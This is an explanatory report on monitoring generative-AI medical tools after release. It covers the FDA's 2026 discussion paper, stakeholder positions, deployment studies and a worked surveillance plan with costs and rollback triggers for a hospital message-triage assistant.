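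The FDA has asked for ideas on how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, including through contracts and technical controls, according to a summary by another law firm, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A useful contract would guarantee notice of any change and a period in which both versions are available. The manufacturer could then run both versions on the same current patients, as in the paired design for PMCF studies.

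Contracts about model versions would not have helped with the 2025 bugs in Anthropic's systems, because the affected models kept their names. Only scheduled checks, run whether or not a change was announced, could have caught them. The bugs degraded only some answers, so a single run of a fixed test set might well have missed them.

The FDA is considering controls for changes, from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to authorisation before the change goes live. It names predetermined change control plans as one possible route, although they cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee.

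### The FDA's discussion paper

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA describes periodic re-benchmarking, periodic review of sampled outputs by clinicians, and monitoring for drift or declining performance. It does not set sample sizes or say how often to check. The paper contains 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), and the FDA asks for advice on who should do the monitoring.

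The level of scrutiny would depend on how independently the tool acts, from giving information to acting with no human supervision, and on how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to spot a bad answer.

Before release, a manufacturer would test the tool on benchmarks and then confirm the result in clinical conditions, for instance through a silent run in a live clinic. Nobody can test every possible conversation, so the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards were stronger.

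Testing less before release and relying more on follow-up can expose patients to errors that a larger test would have caught. Suppose 10,000 patients a month use a tool that makes severe errors in 0.2% of its outputs. A manufacturer that tests 300 outputs before release and finds no severe errors has shown only that the rate is below about 1%. If clinicians review 100 random outputs a week after release, they will take five weeks on average to find the first severe error, and by then patients will have received about 23. A test of 3,000 outputs before release would almost certainly have found some. Whether 23 errors are acceptable depends on what they are and how much good the tool did in those five weeks.

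According to Lenz, an adviser to device companies, FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to settle remaining doubts about some devices, but the agency has been reluctant to use that option. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in April 2026 the agency refused to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, partly because of the limits of monitoring after release. Those limits would apply at least as strongly to language models.

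Companies in a pilot programme called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) can collect data from real use without authorisation before sale, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. If the FDA publishes how many conversations reviewers checked and what they found, the pilot would be the first real test of replacing authorisation before sale with data from real use.

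The FDA also suggests a "Foundation Model Device Master File". A foundation model developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model, and device manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing it. The lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to drug regulation, where a gel capsule maker can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device manufacturers would still have to prove that their own products were safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

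A master file could help a reviewer understand how a supplier trained and tested a model, but it would help much less with follow-up unless the supplier also had to update it with every change. Unlike a gel capsule, whose recipe stays the same for years, a language model may change after release, and a supplier whose main business is not medicine has little reason to volunteer updates.

It is unclear whether the FDA could require any of this. The FDA states that the paper does not address whether the agency's existing legal powers are enough. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before release fit existing processes, while the ideas for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. The current quality rules require new testing after release when a tool's design changes, but a tool can drift without a design change.

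Formal rules for monitoring tools built on language models may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. The agency authorised its first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly given it the power to do so, and it may work out monitoring conditions for language models in the same way, one product at a time.

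### What industry, clinicians and patients want

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two-part view of risk but wants the FDA to test specific tasks under defined conditions instead of a general "competency". It also warns against treating every tool for patients as high-risk.

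The argument for testing tasks separately is sound and also applies to follow-up. If a tool does ten tasks equally often and gets 20 percentage points worse at one, its average performance falls by only two points. The Chamber also asks the FDA to count both overestimates and underestimates when evaluating tools that advise on urgency, since sending everyone to the emergency department does harm too. If a hospital tracked only missed emergencies, a tool that began sending everyone there would appear to improve.

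Manufacturers' groups mostly resist new monitoring duties. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued after a 2024 meeting that the FDA already had enough power over generative AI before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its approval routes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). When the FDA asked in 2025 about measuring AI devices in use, AdvaMed warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. Existing quality rules require companies to investigate complaints, but patients who get fluent, wrong advice may not realize it is wrong and so may never complain.

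Some companies want the FDA to be involved. Sharif Vakili, the head of UpDoc, which uses AI agents to follow up patients between visits, told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership companies would face a patchwork of rules or a reaction to bad actors. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman said many other companies were sticking to products that avoid device rules until the FDA explains what it will require.

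Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Developers have the test cases, the old versions and the engineers, but they do not have the patient's record or know what happened to the patient afterwards, so clinicians at the hospital would still have to do much of the sampled review, whoever pays for it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well but that this is "not always happening".

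Patients' representatives are most concerned about products the paper may not cover. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health purposes.

### What deployments have measured

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The published data from real use therefore come from tools that reached clinics by other routes.

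*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports the largest such study, which took place at 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. It tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with an explanation if something looks wrong. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without it. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 independent physicians reviewed the records from a random sample of 5,666.

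Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. About a week later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of the other patients said they felt no better, a difference that could be due to chance. The fall in errors is good evidence that the tool improved care, and few AI devices have such evidence. However, reviewers identified errors from the clinicians' notes, so part of the fall may come from better notes.

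The study shows how much a review of sampled records can establish about rare errors. If half of the 5,666 records came from clinicians with the tool, finding no severe error of a particular kind among them would put its rate at no more than about 0.1%. After Penda put more effort into training and support, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell from more than a third to about a fifth among clinicians who had the tool. This improvement came from a change in the clinicians, so a hospital that later cut the training could lose it without any change in the model.

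Most other evidence concerns AI scribes. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two commercial scribes or to neither. One scribe reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. Physicians reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies. Occasional impressions from doctors who must also correct the notes are a weak basis for estimating an error rate, and they provide no baseline for detecting a decline in accuracy.

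Neither study was designed to detect a decline. Each compared clinicians with and without a tool over a few months, and nobody has published a comparison of the same tool's error rates in the same clinics a year apart. By the time the Kenyan results appeared in July 2025, OpenAI had released newer models than the one tested.

### Tools outside device law

PMCF is required only for medical devices, and many language-model tools in medicine are not devices. The FDA's 2024 briefing lists clinical documentation and requests for insurance approval as examples of administrative uses. Some decision support for clinicians is also exempt in the United States. In August 2026 the FDA left open which generative functions count as devices, a question Covington considers critical for many developers.

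Consumer products can also stay outside the rules. In 2024, Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users personal wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before release.

A tool can fall outside the definition of a medical device even if its errors could cause serious harm. For example, if an AI scribe invents a penicillin allergy, other doctors may read it in the record for years and avoid the best antibiotic. The definition also differs between countries. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, products that summarise consultations with generative AI are likely to be medical devices, so a scribe may need a surveillance plan in Britain but not in the United States.

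General chatbots are the largest group without follow-up duties. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. According to a study in *JMIR Mental Health*, nearly a quarter of people who use large language models have used one for their mental health. Hospitals have no records of those conversations, so only the companies that run the chatbots could sample them, and device law does not require the companies to do so.

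## What each design would have caught, and a combined plan

Researchers found most of the documented declines in performance by analysing stored records, often years after they happened. How soon a PMCF study, a registry, a PSUR or sentinel-style surveillance would have found them is a matter of judgement. According to the scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, direct evidence on monitoring tools in live use comes from a small number of studies, mostly in high-income countries and weighted towards radiology.

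### Four declines replayed

The entries in the table below are judgements, not measured results. They assume that all four instruments were already running when the trouble began, which is generous, and that they worked like this:

- The PMCF study follows one group of patients and compares the tool's sensitivity with a fixed minimum every six months.
- The registry records the version, equipment, output and outcome for every use, and reports a month after each quarter ends.
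- The manufacturer writes a PSUR three months after each year ends, using the standard tables.
- The sentinel system charts the tool's outputs every week at each site and checks predictions as soon as outcomes are known. For a language model, it also runs 300 fixed test cases every night.

| Case | PMCF study | Registry | PSUR | Sentinel-style surveillance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
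| Sepsis alerts surge in spring 2020 | Probably missed | 1 to 4 months | 3 to 15 months, diluted | 1 to 2 weeks | Nurses complained, and one hospital paused the alerts after 3 to 4 weeks |
| Veterans' risk score overestimates risk | Missed | 4 to 7 months | Missed | 3 to 4 months | Researchers reported it after more than 5 years |
| Scanner upgrade triples mammography recalls | Missed | 1 to 4 months | 3 to 15 months, if users complained | 1 week | Researchers reported it after at least 4 years; not in live use |
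| Silent fault in a supplier's language model | Probably missed | Probably missed | Missed | 1 night to 2 months | Users complained for about a month |

The PMCF study does badly because its endpoint is sensitivity. In the first three cases the tool raised more alerts or overestimated risk, and its sensitivity probably held steady or rose. A study that also tracked positive predictive value would have found two of these problems within six months and the third, in the veterans' score, within nine, because that score's outcomes take 90 days. Sensitivity would have been the right endpoint for *Conversation Connect*, which began missing patients who were close to death.

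For the sepsis model, a weekly chart would have caught the rise in alerts a week or two before the nurses did, because the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 15% within two weeks of the first Covid-19 case. But the chart would not have shown whether the alerts were wrong, which is still unknown and would have been easy to check. Before the pandemic, about 12% of alerts at Michigan were correct. Checking 150 alerts would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share to 6%, and the 24 hospitals were producing that many alerts every three hours.

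The error in the veterans' score would have been even easier to catch. By 2020 the score predicted an average risk of 3.7% when the true figure was 3.0%. Detecting that gap takes about 4,200 patients, and the VA scores more than five million people a week. The delay happened because nobody compared predicted with actual risk, so almost any method that did would have caught the error years earlier.

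For mammography, detecting the problem depends on analyzing each machine separately. If the five machines shared the work equally, each handled about 72 examinations a week. A rise in the recall rate from 11% to 30% on one machine would mean about 22 recalls a week instead of eight, which would be easy to notice. The registry would have been slower, but its record of the scanner software would have identified the cause.

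The language-model case is the hardest. The supplier's faults in 2025 came without a new version, so a comparison planned for each update would never have started, and every registry record would have shown the same version as before. Only the nightly test might have caught them. Suppose 24 of its 300 cases fail on a normal night and the alarm is set at 38 failures, which gives about one false alarm a year. A fault that spoiled 10% of answers would almost certainly trigger the alarm on the first night. At 3% it would take about six nights, and at 1% nearly two months, by which time the supplier might have fixed the fault.

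### A plan for a message triage assistant

Suppose a company sells a triage assistant to 20 European hospitals that each receive 5,000 patient messages a month. The tool runs on another company's language model. It rates each message as an emergency, urgent or routine, and drafts a reply. A nurse reads every message in the order the tool sets and edits the draft.

On current evidence, the nurse is still needed. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested triage tools on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled the messages without seeing the tools' answers and found a hazard in 8.2% of them. No tool reached the target for working without a physician, 80% on both sensitivity and specificity, though newer versions have since replaced the language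 models tested. One screening set-up caught 85.5% of the hazards but flagged 73% of all messages, and it still missed 12 hazards per 1,000 messages. If one in 12 of those misses were severe, severe errors would occur in 0.1% of messages, the figure used below.

The plan has six parts, which the manufacturer would write into its PMCF plan:

1. Every night, the manufacturer runs the 300 fixed cases through the same servers, prompt and settings as live messages. A second model grades the answers against clinicians' criteria.
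2. Every week, two clinicians at each hospital grade 20 randomly chosen outputs. Six come from the 5% of messages that a keyword rule marks as risky and 14 from the rest.
3. For every message, the software sends a registry record with the model, prompt and document-library versions, the urgency rating, the nurse's decision, and any emergency visit or admission in the next seven days.
4. Every week, an analyst updates one cumulative chart of severe errors for all hospitals together, and a separate chart for each hospital of the share of messages rated urgent.
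5. Before each update, the old and new versions rate the same 4,000 recent messages.
6. Every year, the manufacturer writes a PSUR with a row for each version, giving the number of reviews, the weighted error rate, the alarms and the pauses.

The test cases should come mostly from real messages with identifying details removed. Basu and colleagues found colloquial language in 59% of real messages but in 20% of those scripted by physicians. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians asked to guess which cases were synthetic recognised 86% of them.

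The same study shows why the fixed cases matter. It tested Hyperscribe, a scribe that turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's chart. The manufacturer ran seven versions on 823 cases. Changes to prompts and structure left the median score at 83% to 84%, and newer foundation models raised it to 95%. The supplier's models affected the score more than the manufacturer's own changes did, and a worse model could lower it just as much. The manufacturer ran these tests on its own planned changes, so they would not have caught a silent fault.

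In the fifth part, clinicians need to read only the messages on which the two versions disagree. Basu and colleagues calculated that about 150 hazards are enough to detect a five-percentage-point difference in sensitivity, but that holds only if nearly every disagreement favors the same version. If the new version misses 7.5% of hazards that the old one caught and catches 2.5% that the old one missed, the comparison needs about 310 hazards. The 4,000 messages would contain about 330.

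A new version would then go to two hospitals for two weeks before the other 18. The sepsis and mammography cases suggest that a limited release is good at exposing excessive alerts. It also exposes practical faults. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that when Penda Health introduced AI Consult in its Kenyan clinics, staff who shadowed clinicians found that slow systems were delaying the feedback, which earlier testing had not revealed. But two hospitals reviewing 40 messages a week, 12 of them risky, would find a severe error only about once every five weeks, so finding none in two weeks is little evidence that the new version is safe.

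### Triggers, pauses and rollback

| Signal | Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly test | 38 or more of 300 cases fail | Rerun at once; if it fails again, return to the previous version or switch the tool off everywhere | Manufacturer's engineer on call |
| Severe errors in risky messages | The cumulative chart reaches 4 | Double the reviews for two weeks and consider a pause | Safety panel |
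| Severe errors in other messages | Three in a quarter | Look for a common cause and consider a pause | Safety panel |
| Share rated urgent at one hospital | That hospital's chart raises an alarm | Check for local changes and read 50 recent messages | Hospital's clinical lead |
| A patient comes to harm | One case | Pause the tool at that hospital and report the incident | Hospital's clinical lead |
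| Comparison before an update | The new version misses more hazards, by a margin chance would produce less than one time in 20 | Do not release it | Safety panel |

The safety panel consists of the manufacturer's head of safety and the clinical leads of two hospitals, so the hospitals can outvote the company. If each chart gives one false alarm every 125 weeks, these triggers would together produce about ten a year, eight of them from the individual hospitals' charts.

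Published plans have a similar structure but specify less. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Stanford Health Care uses, which covers system integrity, performance and impact and ties monitoring to specific actions. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) gives a more specific example, in which a heart-scan tool has an expected positive predictive value of 0.75 to 0.85 and a value below 0.72 over at least 50 consecutive cases might prompt an investigation.

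Those numbers are less precise than they look. If the true value were still 0.80, chance would put the result below 0.72 in about 6% of batches of 50. If the true value had fallen to 0.70, the trigger would miss the decline 45% of the time. Ardic and Dinc present their templates as unvalidated concepts, and the plan here is also unvalidated.

Stopping the tool should be easier than restarting it. A nurse can ignore any rating, a clinical lead can pause the tool at one hospital without asking anyone, and the engineer on call can pause it everywhere. Only the panel can turn it back on. A pause would go as follows:

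1. The engineer switches to the last approved version, if the supplier still offers it and it passes the nightly test.
2. If the fault is in the supplier's own systems, the old version may fail too. The engineer then turns off the ratings and drafts, and messages appear in order of arrival, with the keyword rule still marking the risky ones.
3. Nurses reread the risky messages received since the last good test. Three days of messages from all the hospitals is about 10,000, of which about 500 are risky.
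4. The panel restarts the tool after three good nights and 300 reviewed outputs without a severe error. That many clean reviews shows only that the rate is no higher than about 1%, so reviewers keep the doubled sample for another month.

Nurses also need to remember how to work without the ratings. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn that language models can erode staff's skills, which makes a failing tool hard to take offline. They suggest that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI. Each hospital could turn the ratings off for a randomly chosen half-day every month, which would also let staff practise the pause procedure.

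Kellogg and colleagues also propose pooling signals from all the tools that use the same model. In their hypothetical example, three summarising tools each leave out information too rarely for anyone to notice, but the combined figures show that the model fails on very long inputs. If a hospital's triage assistant and scribe use the same model, an alarm from the triage assistant should prompt a check of the scribe. Pooling would hide a fault that affects only one tool, though, so it should supplement the separate charts.

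### How many reviewers the plan needs

Clinicians need to review about 8,000 messages to detect a doubling of severe errors from 0.1% to 0.2%. At 20 reviews a week, one hospital would take 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, and the tool would have changed many times by then. Twenty hospitals reviewing a combined 400 messages a week would take 20 weeks.

Reading more of the risky messages shortens the time to detection further. If 80% of severe errors occur in the risky 5% of messages, the 120 risky messages in each week's sample contain about two severe errors on average. A cumulative chart with the same settings as the earlier one for brain bleeds would detect a doubling of the severe error rate after about five weeks, with a false alarm about every two years. The 280 ordinary messages are included to catch a fault that affects only patients who sound calm. Without such a fault, they would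 rarely contain a severe error.

Counting all missed hazards as well as severe errors would give an even earlier warning. At a baseline of 12 misses per 1,000 messages, detecting a doubling takes about 660 random reviews, which would take the 20 hospitals less than two weeks and a single hospital 33 weeks. Minor and severe misses may not rise together, so this warning should prompt more reviews rather than a pause.

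The table below estimates the yearly cost for all 20 hospitals, assuming five minutes per review and four updates a year. Shah and colleagues put computing at about 44 cents per test case, and their figures imply that clinicians' time costs about $100 an hour. The analyst's cost is an assumption.

| Work | Clinician hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians grade 400 messages a week | 3,467 | $347,000 |
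| A third settles disagreements on a tenth of them | 173 | $17,000 |
| Two clinicians read 320 disagreements at each update | 213 | $21,000 |
| Two clinicians write criteria for 60 new test cases | 36 | $4,000 |
| Computing for the nightly test | | $48,000 |
| One full-time analyst | | $150,000 |
| Total | 3,889 | $587,000 |

That is about $29,000 per hospital, or 49 cents per message. Routine reviews would take three and a half hours of clinicians' time a week at each hospital. Writing the first 300 test cases would take another 180 hours. The computing figure is probably too high, because Hyperscribe processes whole consultations and triage messages are shorter.

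A single hospital running the same plan alone would pay about $240,000 a year, since the analyst, the nightly test and the update comparisons cost the same for one hospital as for 20. It would also still need years to collect enough reviews. Most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring, according to IHI, an American healthcare-quality nonprofit. It describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. Under the shared plan, a small hospital would need only the clinician and someone in IT.

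### Who pays, who holds the data and why a company may not look

The manufacturer should pay, because it profits from the tool and can spread the cost over all its customers. Hospitals would no doubt pay part of it through higher prices. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that vendors must be responsible for the integrity of what they sell, and asked for standards that include thresholds for further evaluation. It also wanted to exempt decision support that is not legally a device, partly because hospitals build some of those tools for only a few months' use. An exemption is reasonable for a six-month project, but exempting the whole category would also cover products that stay in use for years.

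Public money may cover some of the work. ECRI (2026) announced its FDA contract on 3 December, but a contract for AI devices in general is unlikely to pay for weekly reviews of one company's product.

The hospitals have the messages, the nurses' decisions and the later diagnoses. The manufacturer has the prompts and the logs, and only the supplier knows when it has changed its model or servers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) expects developers to track drift while hospitals check safety in the clinic, and warns that separate data stores may limit monitoring across organisations. Under the plan, messages would stay at each hospital. An independent body, such as a university, would keep the charts and receive only the coded records and reviewers' grades. The hospitals' contracts with the manufacturer should set out these duties in advance, as *Governing medical AI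 under the EU AI Act* recommends for monitoring under that law.

A manufacturer has good commercial reasons not to look for severe errors. The reviewers in this plan would find about 100 a year, and the manufacturer would have to report them in its PSUR. A rival with an identical tool and no reviewers might receive three complaints and appear far safer. Finding errors also creates duties to investigate, correct and report them, and gives injured patients' lawyers evidence.

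Buyers are poorly placed to correct this. From January 2025, American rules required certified health record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its performance and how the developer would monitor it. A rule finalised on 26 October 2026 removed that requirement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

Manufacturers reply that existing quality rules already require them to monitor their products. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, a manufacturers' association lists duties to monitor feedback, handle complaints and improve products, and Olympus, which makes endoscopes, says companies already assess device logs. Logs would show a surge in alerts, but not that a message labelled "routine" described a heart attack. Complaints wouldn't reveal that error either if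 the nurse caught it.

Hospitals may also prefer not to measure a tool's error rate. Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organisations. A hospital that measures a high error rate and keeps using the tool is in a worse legal position than one that never measured it. The law professor Price (2026) points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that a hospital that does find a fault has no obvious way to tell others. ECRI shares its findings with whoever submits a report, but under the plan all 20 hospitals would see the same results every month.

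Regulators could reward companies for monitoring their tools after release. The hospital association suggests letting manufacturers with detailed monitoring plans cover several uses of a tool in fewer FDA applications. The FDA would need to check the results as well as the plans, or companies could write good plans without carrying them out.

Contracts can change the incentives sooner. The 20 hospitals could employ the reviewers themselves and charge the manufacturer 49 cents for every message the tool handles, so the company wouldn't save money by finding fewer errors. The contract could also require the manufacturer to switch the tool off if the reviews stop for a month.
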